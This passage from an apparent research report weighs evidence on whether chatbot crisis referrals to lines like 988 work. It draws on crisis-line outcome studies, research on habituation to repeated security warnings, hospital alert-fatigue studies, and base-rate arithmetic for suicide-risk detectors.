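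The pattern was similarly weak for ResourceBot. When intent was high, participants said they were unlikely to use the resources in 27 of 48 cases, compared with 21 of 48 when it was low. But they also chose "very likely" slightly more often when intent was high, four times versus two. Help negation is probably real on average, but it seems too weak to justify assuming that a person in great danger won't respond.

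If few users act on a chatbot's first crisis referral, that chatbot's repetition can't be the reason, but repetition elsewhere might be. Users may have already seen the 988 number dozens of times, since newspapers routinely attach the same message to stories about suicide. For example, the Associated Press report by Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, appeared on the PBS website with an editor's note telling readers to call or text 988.

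### What contact does for the people who make it

People generally feel better by the end of a conversation with a crisis line. Spahn and colleagues reviewed two decades of research and included nine studies of telephone lines and seven of text-based services. In one, Gould and colleagues monitored 1,507 calls to the US Lifeline, which later became 988. Callers whose counselors had completed a particular course in suicide intervention ended the call less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed than other callers. In a study of the Lifeline's chat service, 13,130 users completed a survey. Among those who were suicidal, two-thirds found the chat helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal at the end.

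Studies of what happens after the call are scarcer. Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up calls from Lifeline centers, and 79.6% believed the calls had stopped them from killing themselves, though they had to guess what they would have done without the calls. In another study by the team, 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers whom counselors had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Callers already in treatment were more likely to do so, so not all of the 44% began care because of the call.

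Almost none of this research has a control group that received no help. People tend to call when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later whatever they did. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 16% of respondents went to sleep instead of calling a helpline after talking to an AI system about their crisis. If they had called a crisis line first, their calming down would probably have been counted as an effect of the call in a before-and-after study. Surveys at the end of a call also miss anyone who hung up angry. Comparing trained with untrained counselors avoids some of these problems, but it can't show how either group compares with no call.

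A systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found the same weakness in research on longer-term outcomes. It identified 17 studies that followed people for between about a week and four years. Most tracked a single group before and after, and only one was a randomized trial. Such trials are understandably rare, since researchers can't leave suicidal callers unanswered to create a comparison group. Spahn and colleagues call the evidence for phone and text services robust, though they did not formally assess the quality of the studies. That description fits the finding that callers usually feel better at the end of a call, but it is too strong for any claim about how many suicides the calls prevent.

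The callers in these studies had also decided to call, mostly without a chatbot suggesting it. Someone who calls only because of a referral might benefit either more or less than they did. Of Coppersmith's 74 participants, 25 had called a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.12 out of 5. That rating is hard to reconcile with the satisfaction callers reported in other studies, but both samples are skewed. Coppersmith recruited people who were still suicidal, and so would have missed anyone whom a call had helped permanently.

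Deaths are harder to count selectively. A research letter in JAMA by Vishal Patel and colleagues used death records from 1999 to 2024 to compare suicides after 988's launch in July 2022 with the number that earlier trends would predict (HealthDay, *Launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides*, 2026). Among people aged 15 to 34, there were 35,529 suicides between the launch and the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the expected 39,901. The shortfall was 18.2% in the states where answered calls grew most and 10.6% in those with low uptake (AJMC, *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths*, 2026). The reductions were also smaller among people over 65, who use the lifeline less (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026).

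The differences between states and age groups are what we would expect if 988 saved lives. But the 10.6% shortfall in low-uptake states suggests that much of the national figure has some other cause, or that the projection was too high. The gap of 7.6 percentage points between the two groups of states is a fairer guess at the effect of the extra calls, but it may still be too high, because states that answered more calls may also have spent more on other mental health care. The researchers don't claim that 988 was the only cause.

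988 routed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency in charge mainly tracks how many contacts arrive, what share are answered and how quickly. These measures help show whether someone who follows a referral will get through, but they can't show whether that person is better off afterwards.

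### Whether a single referral can do harm

The most worrying result comes from *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2022), which examined the later searches of 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to online mental health screening tools. Raters recorded what each site contained, including any referral to in-person treatment, digital treatment or crisis services. People whose tool referred them to in-person care later began searching for ways to end their lives at a rate about 73% higher than people whose tool gave no such referral (hazard ratio 1.727, p = 0.007). The researchers warned that these referrals could put people at greater risk and called for large randomized trials.

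The association may well have another explanation, because nobody assigned people to tools at random. A site about severe depression is more likely than a casual mood quiz to recommend seeing a professional, and it also attracts people who are already more unwell. The association could also be due to chance. The raters recorded at least five features of the sites and the team followed six kinds of later search, which allows 30 comparisons. If the team made all 30 and they were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.007 by chance about 19% of the time.

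The paper's abstract ties the finding specifically to in-person care and mentions no such association for referrals to crisis services. Someone who learns that they need treatment, then finds that it costs too much or has a long waiting list, could lose hope, which might explain the association. That would apply less to a free line that usually answers within minutes.

In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analyzed ten months of searches from the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They found no sign that helpline notices led people to look for more harmful material, and concluded that the notices do no harm. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the abstract gives a P value of .42 for the effect of displaying a notice on later suicide-related searches, but the results give that value for the effect of clicking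 on one. People who clicked searched again 38.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for people who didn't.

Their main statistical model couldn't reliably estimate the effect of displaying a notice either. It used data from Bing, which showed notices in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so the model could barely separate the effect of a notice from the effect of living in one of those places. The standard error was more than three times the size of the estimate. A better test compares Google, which did show notices in Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing in the same places. In Hong Kong, 75.0% of Google users and 69.6% of Bing users made further suicide-related searches. In Taiwan, 75.5% of Google users and 80.1% of Bing users did. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance, so the notices could still have had a modest benefit or done modest harm.

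Cheng and Yom-Tov recommended keeping the notices and putting more effort into the results below them. The share of suicide prevention pages among those results was the only factor they could link to later searches for help.

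## Why a repeated message gets less attention

People stop attending to most things that recur without consequence, such as a ticking clock or a website's cookie notice. If attention to crisis referrals also fades, it will probably follow the pattern that researchers have found for habituation. Thompson and Spencer described nine characteristics of habituation in 1966, and Florida State University's course handout *Characteristics of Habituation* lists them. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the later revision by Rankin and colleagues.

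The response usually declines steeply at first, then more slowly until it levels off. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) treats only this decline and the recovery after a break as necessary for habituation, and the other features as present in some habituating systems but not all.

Several of the optional features matter for a crisis referral. With more frequent repetition, the response both declines and recovers faster. It also declines faster for weak stimuli than for strong ones, so a discreet notice might lose attention sooner than a prominent one. The decline spreads to similar stimuli, so a person can be partly habituated to something they have never seen. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, can restore the response to the original, but this effect, called dishabituation, weakens each time.

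Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues explain these features with a model in which people respond less to whatever is already in their memory. A message seen a minute ago is still in memory, so the second showing has less effect, but that memory soon fades. The surroundings in which a message usually appears can also remind people of it, and this effect lasts from one session to the next. If this model is right, someone who always sees a referral when they confide in a chatbot would come to expect it there and would respond less to it, even after a long break.

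Smart and colleagues reduce the two necessary characteristics to a memory *x*, which each stimulus *u* raises and which fades with time:

> d*x*/d*t* = β*u* − α*x*  and  response = *u* / (1 + *x*ᴺ)

Here β is how strongly the stimulus adds to the memory, α is how fast the memory fades, and *N* controls how sharply the response falls as the memory builds up. Suppose, for illustration, that each referral adds 1 to *x*, that *x* halves every day, and that *N* is 1. The tenth referral within half an hour would get about 10% of the attention the first got. With one referral a day, attention would settle at about 50%, and with one a week it would stay at 99%. The last figure is probably too high for people, because this simple version leaves out habituation that lasts for weeks.

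### Five days in a brain scanner

Most of the direct evidence on repeated messages comes from computer security, where researchers worry that people click through warnings without reading them. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at such warnings and found that activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time they saw one (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015).

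Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, 15 adults aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days in a row. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content of the warnings was. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty were polymorphic, meaning that they looked different from one showing to the next. They could have an added symbol or a red background, or they could jiggle or zoom in. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, some of them new each day, which let the team separate habituation from tiredness.

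Brain activity in the visual areas fell with repetition within a day, and activity in a region called the insula fell from day to day. An eye tracker also counted fixations, the brief pauses during which the eye takes in detail. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations with each showing, or roughly 0.76 fewer by the fourth showing than at the first. By the next day they had regained about 0.37, half the loss. This overnight recovery appeared to shrink over the week in both eye-tracking measures, but not in the brain scans.

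Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. Eye-tracking estimates showed fixations falling about 35% more slowly for polymorphic warnings than for fixed ones within a day, and about 21% more slowly across the week. Changing the appearance did not improve overnight recovery on any measure. In an earlier report of the same experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) called the polymorphic design "substantially more resistant" to habituation, which seems to overstate the eye-tracking results.

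An alarming message may get more attention than a neutral one at first but lose it just as quickly. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. The warnings produced more activity than the ordinary screens in three brain regions, including one linked to the anticipation of unpleasant events. With repetition, the response to both kinds of image declined at a similar rate in those regions, while activity rose in areas associated with mind wandering.

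### Three weeks in an app store

Vance and colleagues point out that people who only glance at a familiar warning may still recognize it and do the safe thing because they have already decided to. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that recorded what people did.

The researchers built an app store and asked students to install, try out and rank three unfamiliar apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Four of these were risky: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. Students were not supposed to install any app that requested one of these. They had to pass a quiz on the rule and were warned that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. The researchers pretended to have no connection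 with the store, so the danger would have seemed real.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 per student per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed its appearance each time for the other 47. The team made 16 variations, half of them animated, and switched to a new set of four every four days.

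Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students with the fixed warning rejected 55% and students with the polymorphic warning rejected 76%. The paper's statistical model estimates how quickly this happened. For the fixed warning, the log-odds of rejecting a risky app after *n* earlier warnings are:

> 2.082 − 0.027*n*

To turn log-odds *L* into a probability, one calculates 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)). This gives about 89% at *n* = 0. Fifteen days at 4.74 warnings a day make 71 warnings, at which point the log-odds are 0.165 and the probability is 54%. For the polymorphic warning, the model adds 0.238 at the start and 0.015 for each earlier warning:

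> 2.082 + 0.238 − (0.027 − 0.015)*n* = 2.320 − 0.012*n*

At *n* = 71, this is 1.468, or about 81%. The odds of rejecting a risky app halved every 26 warnings with the fixed design and every 58 warnings with the changing one.

These calculations leave out the model's term for recovery after a break, so they shouldn't match the observed figures exactly. The polymorphic estimate is 81%, compared with the observed 76%, and including recovery would raise it further. Most of the gap is probably because the formula describes a typical student, while the observed figure is an average over students who differed a lot, which pulls high percentages down towards 50%. Adjusting for this variation, as estimated from the paper's fit statistics, lowers the 81% to about 77%.

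### Whether the students had simply learned that nothing happens

Vance and colleagues suggest that their result may reflect the "crying wolf" effect described earlier rather than habituation. None of the students who installed a risky app suffered harm, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms.

The team's main reply is that students who saw the polymorphic warning had the same harmless experience and still rejected many more of the risky apps. This is a good argument that appearance mattered, but the rival explanation could still account for part of the decline. Adherence fell by 32 points with the fixed warning and by 11 points with the polymorphic one. Habituation could account for the 21-point difference. The remaining 11 points could reflect habituation that the new designs failed to prevent, growing disbelief, or fatigue with the task. Some of the animations may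 also have made students wait a moment before tapping, which could help even those paying full attention.

In a later experiment, people could lose money by ignoring a warning. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, paid online workers a small bonus for each safe message they opened and took away the whole bonus if they opened an unsafe one. (They offered everyone the full bonus afterwards, without saying so in advance.) Among 1,236 participants, the threat of losing money reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Seeing 20 dialogs first instead of one increased wrong choices by 16 points. The best-fitting statistical model had no interaction between money and repetition, so there was no sign that the threat of losing money weakened the effect of repetition.

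However, participants in this experiment who saw more dialogs encountered unsafe ones less often, so they might reasonably have expected the next one to be safe. Similarly, a chatbot user who has seen thirty referrals has usually seen nothing terrible follow any of them.

*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, distinguishes two kinds of habituation. Some defectors became less fearful because they had learned more about the actual risks and could protect themselves more precisely (adaptive habituation), while others relaxed only because time had passed without visible harm (erosive habituation). The same distinction may apply to chatbot users. Someone who knows what 988 offers and when they would use it can skim the referral without losing much, but someone who skims it because nothing has happened so far may be worse off.

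### How well the findings have held up

No independent team appears to have repeated the three-week field experiment, though Busse and colleagues did repeat an older experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. In that experiment, people dismissed a series of pop-ups by clicking "Yes" until one told them to click "No" instead. One version of the pop-up made people move the cursor across the important text before they could click "Yes". The table shows how many noticed the new instruction at once:

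| Earlier pop-ups | Plain, original | Plain, repeat | Swipe, original | Swipe, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Attention to the plain pop-up fell in both experiments. Repetition seemed to barely weaken the swipe design in the first experiment, but in the replication the design lost about a third of its effect by the twentieth pop-up, although it still did better than the plain one. The finding that people habituate to on-screen messages therefore looks solid, but promising results for any particular remedy may shrink when others test it. The evidence for polymorphic warnings is especially narrow, since most of it comes from an overlapping group of researchers and from young adult participants.

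Recent work has focused on how habituation spreads. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment showing that people who have learned to disregard everyday notifications also disregard security warnings. The paper argues that this can happen even with warnings that people have never seen before and can consciously tell apart from notifications. Giving the warning a distinct look, or making people interact with it differently, reduced the effect.

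Chatbot users may have seen hundreds of cookie notices, reminders that AI can make mistakes, and suggestions to consult a professional before their first crisis referral. If the referral resembles these messages, users may already pay less attention to it. This could be one reason uptake is low from the start, though nobody seems to have tested it with crisis messages.

### What carries over to a crisis referral

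A crisis referral is much like the warnings in these experiments. It takes nearly the same form each time, may appear often, and interrupts something the user would rather be doing. People habituate most readily under these conditions, so users probably pay less attention to the twentieth identical banner than to the first.

But nobody in these studies was in distress. The participants were mostly healthy students or paid online workers, and the messages concerned their phones or a small payment. A message about whether the reader might die is far more personal and may hold attention better, but distress could also make it harder to read carefully. Even personal danger may not fully prevent attention from fading. *Impaired hypoglycaemia awareness in type 1 diabetes* compares habituation to the way symptoms and anxiety weaken in people with diabetes who have repeated episodes of low blood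 sugar, even though the danger remains. However, that is a bodily signal and only distantly comparable to a paragraph of text.

Repeating an unpleasant message can also strengthen the emotional response to it. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues describe a proposal that people can habituate to the sight or sound of something unpleasant while their emotional response to it grows, and that this growth may hide the habituation. A user might therefore read less of each referral while disliking it more, so irritation wouldn't prove that they were still reading.

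How a message appears also affects how much attention it gets. A security warning blocks the screen until the user responds. A referral inside a chatbot's reply requires no response, so a reader can skip to the next paragraph, but it is part of a reply they want to read. A separate banner is more like the warnings in the experiments, so the findings probably apply better to banners than to referrals the chatbot writes itself.

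The biggest difference is in what people have to do. Students in the app store knew the right answer and could give it with one tap, and their adherence started at 87%. The hotline ad discussed earlier led to calls in 0.61% of showings. If the odds of calling fell with each referral at the rate Vance and colleagues found for fixed warnings, the call rate would drop from 0.61% to about 0.47% after ten referrals, a relative loss of nearly a quarter. The same change in odds would lower adherence in the app store only from 89% to 86%. These figures only illustrate what habituation could do, because people may decide whether to call a crisis line for reasons that have little to do with how closely they read the message.

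People can also remember the information in a referral. Someone who learned from the second referral that they can text 988 doesn't need to read the tenth, and might use the number weeks later without having looked at a referral since. The security studies couldn't measure this, because each warning listed different permissions and students had to read it to know what to do. If habituated users still remember the number, referrals will have lost less of their effect than the fall in attention suggests.

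Repetition may even help at first. Kirwan and colleagues describe a widely accepted advertising theory that an ad becomes more effective over the first few exposures as it grows familiar ("wear-in") and then less effective ("wear-out"). They contrast this with security warnings, where attention drops straight away. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) considers whether repeating safety messages on a chat platform might keep users vigilant or make them stop reacting. For crisis referrals, *e*(*n*) could rise from the first showing to the third before falling.

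The closest available evidence from people at risk shows no sign of rapid habituation. In the ResourceBot study described earlier, participants confirmed their distress more often in later encounters than in the first. However, the people who encountered ResourceBot repeatedly were those who kept reporting suicidal intent, so their distress may have outweighed any habituation.

### What varied messages could gain and cost

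The field experiment gives a rough upper estimate of how much varying a message could help hold attention. With 16 designs in rotation, the odds that people followed the warning fell less than half as fast as they did with a fixed design. New designs become familiar too, as one would expect if dishabituation itself wears off. A company with two alternative banners would probably gain much less.

How much the versions differ should also matter. *Habituation as optimal filtering* presents a mathematical model in which the response returns in proportion to how much a new stimulus differs from the familiar one. Chatbots that write their own referrals already vary the wording a little, but they usually express concern first, then give a phone number, then emergency advice. Replacing "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way" with "That sounds incredibly painful" probably doesn't change the message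 enough for an experienced user to notice.

We don't know whether larger changes in wording would help. Vance and colleagues varied how the warning looked and moved, while the permissions it listed changed in both groups. Abbaraju, Harmon and Song (2019), in *Effect of Dynamic Text on Habituation to Polymorphic Warnings*, proposed changing the text as well. Even if this worked for security warnings, new phrasing might not make a distressed person more likely to read on. Some of the successful visual changes would also be inappropriate in a crisis referral. A flashing or jiggling notice might well get the attention of someone who has just written about wanting to die, but it could also frighten them or seem grotesque.

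Varied wording could also make the message less clear. People can find a familiar number quickly because it always looks the same and appears in the same place, which helps someone who is panicking or drunk. If one version mentions texting and the next mentions only calling, a user might think the service has changed. Clinicians would have to check every version. Variation could slow wear-in, because people would have fewer chances to memorize any one version.

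A sensible compromise would be to keep the service's name, number, hours and contact methods identical every time, and vary only the sentences around them. The chatbot could refer to what the user has just said, which would change the message more than swapping in synonyms would. Companies could also give the referral a distinct style that they never use for anything else. *The Fog of Warnings* supports a distinct style better than the security studies support constant redesign, and this style would not make the referral less clear.

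### What spacing could gain and cost

According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Vance recommended that designers be "as judicious as possible" about how many warnings they show, and only then add visual novelty.

His team's field data suggest that breaks help. In the statistical model, a break of a day or more added 0.787 to the log-odds that a student would reject the app at the next risky warning. At *n* = 71, this raises the estimated chance of rejection from 54% to about 72% for the fixed warning, the same increase as if the student had seen 29 fewer warnings. But the estimate is very imprecise. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes in advance that a break can't make things worse, and a true effect close to zero would fit the data almost as well. The increase also applied only to the first risky warning after the break, so it would do little for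 someone who then saw five referrals in one evening.

No study here tested a gap as short as the roughly two hours Anthropic leaves between banners. Such a gap prevents rapid repetition within one conversation, which should avoid the steepest drops in attention, but attention probably recovers only partly between banners. A nightly chatbot user would still see a banner every night.

Longer gaps between referrals may only partly solve the problem. Earlier research summarized in *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* found that short intervals produce faster but less persistent habituation than long ones. If people respond the same way, spacing referrals out would slow the loss of attention but make it last longer. Habituation can also be tied to the place where it was learned, according to *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021).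 A user who moves to a different app might therefore pay attention again, but a new chat in the same app is probably too familiar to have that effect.

The main drawback of spacing out referrals is that a person's danger can rise between them. If a chatbot waits a full day between referrals, a user who gets one at 8 p.m. after mentioning a vague wish to be dead would not get another at midnight, even if they had begun to describe a plan. The chatbot could avoid the worst of these cases by giving another referral as soon as the user discloses something more serious, provided it can recognize the change.

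## How false alarms and too many alerts teach people to dismiss them

Repetition alone can cause habituation, so people could pay less attention to crisis referrals even if every referral were justified. People can also stop responding because they have learned that an alert is usually wrong or tells them nothing new. Others receive so many alerts that they don't have time to sort the useful ones from the rest. Hospital researchers call all three problems "alarm fatigue" or "alert fatigue."

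Most of the evidence comes from electronic health records, which show doctors and nurses alerts about their patients. Chatbot users differ from doctors in ways that matter later in this report.

### What a million reminders showed

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitization (their term for a declining response to the same alert over time). They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. The clinicians had received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as flu shots and diabetes tests, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, while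 the median acceptance rate for the drug warnings was 0.0%.

The team couldn't check a million alerts by hand to see which were useful, so they counted repeats as a stand-in for useless ones. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. However, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A quarter of the clinicians had a repeat share of 16.5% or less, and another quarter had 35.1% or more. Because the reductions compound, acceptance would be about a third lower at 35.1% than at 16.5%.

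These are differences between clinicians, and the cause could run the other way. A doctor who gives the flu shot at the first reminder may never see that reminder again, while a doctor who dismisses it will see it at the next visit. Doctors who dismiss more reminders would then receive more repeats, even if the repeats had no effect on them. Chatbot logs would have the same problem, since the users most willing to call would drop out of the logs first. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which fits the overload theory poorly. Ancker and colleagues suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explained this result.

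The study also treats repeats as roughly equivalent to false alarms, which is only partly right. A second reminder about an overdue vaccination is still correct, even if the doctor has already decided against it. Likewise, the tenth referral shown to someone who is suicidal isn't a false alarm, though it may be just as uninformative, and better detection of suicidal users wouldn't prevent it.

To test for desensitization, the team followed six newly launched reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu shot reminder for patients over 65, probably because many patients had already gotten the shot from another provider by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

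This is weak evidence against desensitization. Six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians were already dismissing thousands of others. If inattention spreads from familiar notices to new ones, as the security research suggests, clinicians might pay little attention to a new reminder from the start, leaving little room for a decline. The researchers acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect.

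### A recruitment alert that did fade

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to alerts less often over time. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as the record system prompted them to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each successive period. Ancker's team gives the period as one week, but Health Data Management's *Study*, a trade press report, gives it as two. Two weeks fits the totals better, because a response rate that started at about 50% would drop to about 31% after 36 weeks, compared with 19% if it fell weekly, and the researchers observed 35%.

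The physicians' referrals to the trial fell much more, from about 33% of alerts at the start to 9% at the end, according to Health Data Management. The physicians may have run out of suitable patients, or they may have kept answering the alert out of habit after losing interest in the trial. Either way, a company that counted only clicks on a crisis banner could miss most of a similar drop in what users do after clicking.

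The two studies have different implications for crisis referrals. If referrals behave like the recruitment alert, they lose their effect slowly, keeping about 70% of the initial response after eight months, and showing them less often might be enough to preserve their effect. If they behave like Ancker's reminders, time matters little and the loss comes from messages that tell the user nothing new, such as a referral that follows a refusal. The recruitment alert seems closer in form because it was a single message making the same request each time. But it asked doctors to help with research, which they could ignore without guilt, whereas the reminders concerned the health of the patient they were seeing.

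Few other studies can settle the question. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 papers on how hospital staff accept and use these systems, and found little research that followed the same system over time.

### Why doctors say they dismiss alerts

Most of the same team later interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026). The doctors minded the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived several at once. One doctor described reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards knowing only that it wasn't relevant. The same doctor thought people stop noticing an alert after it appears twenty times in a day, "regardless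 of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". The app store experiment described earlier suggests that changing an alert's design can help more than this doctor thought, though it wouldn't make an irrelevant alert relevant.

Some of the doctors had also become suspicious of alerts in general, not just the ones that had first caused their distrust, and some had learned to skip alerts by watching colleagues do it. One reasoned that an important alert wouldn't have a "not now" button. Chatbot users might likewise conclude that a crisis banner with a small X in the corner isn't important.

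Doctors sometimes closed an alert quickly because they recognized it at a glance, but they had still considered it and found it useful. High dismissal rates therefore don't prove that an alert has lost its effect. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a method for measuring alert fatigue in only one. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, doctors who have always dismissed 90% of their alerts have not shown fatigue, and neither have chatbot users who never followed referrals.

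General practitioners describe a similar mixture of irritation and acceptance. Cecil, Dewa and colleagues (2021), in *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care*, interviewed 15 clinicians in England, who commonly said they ignored about 70% of reminders. One distinguished "the infuriating pop-ups" from the serious alerts, which she didn't think anybody had ever complained about. A review of nine studies by Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, found complaints about too many inaccurate reminders, but also doctors who were glad to be reassured that they hadn't missed anything.

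People who create alerts often worry about different mistakes from the people who receive them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 15 clinicians and seven staff who managed alerts at a Boston hospital. Clinicians said they had lost trust in the alerts because of false positives, although they would tolerate false positives for serious dangers. A member of a committee that approves alerts described a strong leaning towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired no more than two a month, partly because the committees that had requested them were reluctant to give them up. Administrators counted an alert as successful if it appeared when it was supposed to.

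The interviewees were mostly volunteers from one hospital, so they may have had unusually strong opinions. Still, the liability and reporting rules described earlier give chatbot companies much the same incentives.

### What happened when hospitals cut or ranked alerts

One response is to remove the least useful alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after a medical center stopped showing its middle tier of drug warnings. Clinicians received fewer alerts and accepted a larger share of them, though that share was still small. In another before-and-after study, which Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterward.

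These improvements may come partly from a change in which alerts are counted. Suppose that doctors accept 2% of one kind of alert and 10% of another, and that both are equally common. The overall acceptance rate is 6%. If the hospital drops the first kind, the rate rises to 10% even if no doctor behaves differently. To show that removing bad alerts restores trust in good ones, researchers would need to find that doctors accepted the remaining alerts more often than before.

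Ranking alerts by severity has produced a more striking result, but the evidence isn't much better. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of hospitals with and without severity tiers. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the system had tiers and 34% where it didn't. The comparison wasn't randomized, and a rate of exactly 100% suggests that the tiered system may not have let doctors override the most severe warnings. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found tiers and automatic suppression of unhelpful alerts feasible, but only in single-site studies.

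Making an alert less obtrusive can make clinicians less likely to act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which a statistical model identified neurology patients at raised risk of a suicide attempt. In 289 visits, the clinician got a pop-up recommending that they assess the patient, and in 307 the record showed only a small notice at the side of the screen. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice.

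That gap is a warning to any company that wants to shrink its crisis banner after the first showing, because an unobtrusive notice may not help anyone. But the pop-up was rare in this trial, whose 71 clinicians received an average of about eight alerts of either kind over six months, compared with thousands of reminders a year in Ancker's study. We can't tell whether the pop-up would have kept its advantage if it had appeared at every visit.

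We also don't know how many of these alerts were justified. The model estimated the average patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The hospital's records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts. The records may have missed some attempts, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics.

### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time

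The detector tested on Reddit posts would raise several false alarms for every true one if real risk were rare, and even a much better detector has this problem. Suppose that users send a chatbot one million messages, and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, come from people in crisis. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the messages from people in crisis. It has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of the rest. The chatbot shows a referral after every message that the detector flags:

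> true referrals = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
>
> false referrals = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
>
> share that are right = 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

In this invented example, more than nine in ten referrals would go to someone who wasn't in crisis. Real alerts can do as badly. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) applied a suicide-risk model to 1.4 million mental health visits in California. If the model had flagged the riskiest 5% of visits, 6.4% of its alerts would have been right, and it would have missed more than half of the cases in which a suicide attempt followed within 90 days.

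In the invented example, the most effective improvement is to raise specificity. A detector that was right about 99.9% of the safe messages would raise a tenth as many false alarms, and nearly half of its referrals would be right. Usually, though, a company can't simply choose this. If it makes an existing detector more cautious about flagging messages, the detector will also miss more people in crisis. The last row of the table supposes that sensitivity falls to 80%:

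| Sensitivity | Specificity | True referrals | Crisis messages missed | False referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 950 | 50 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

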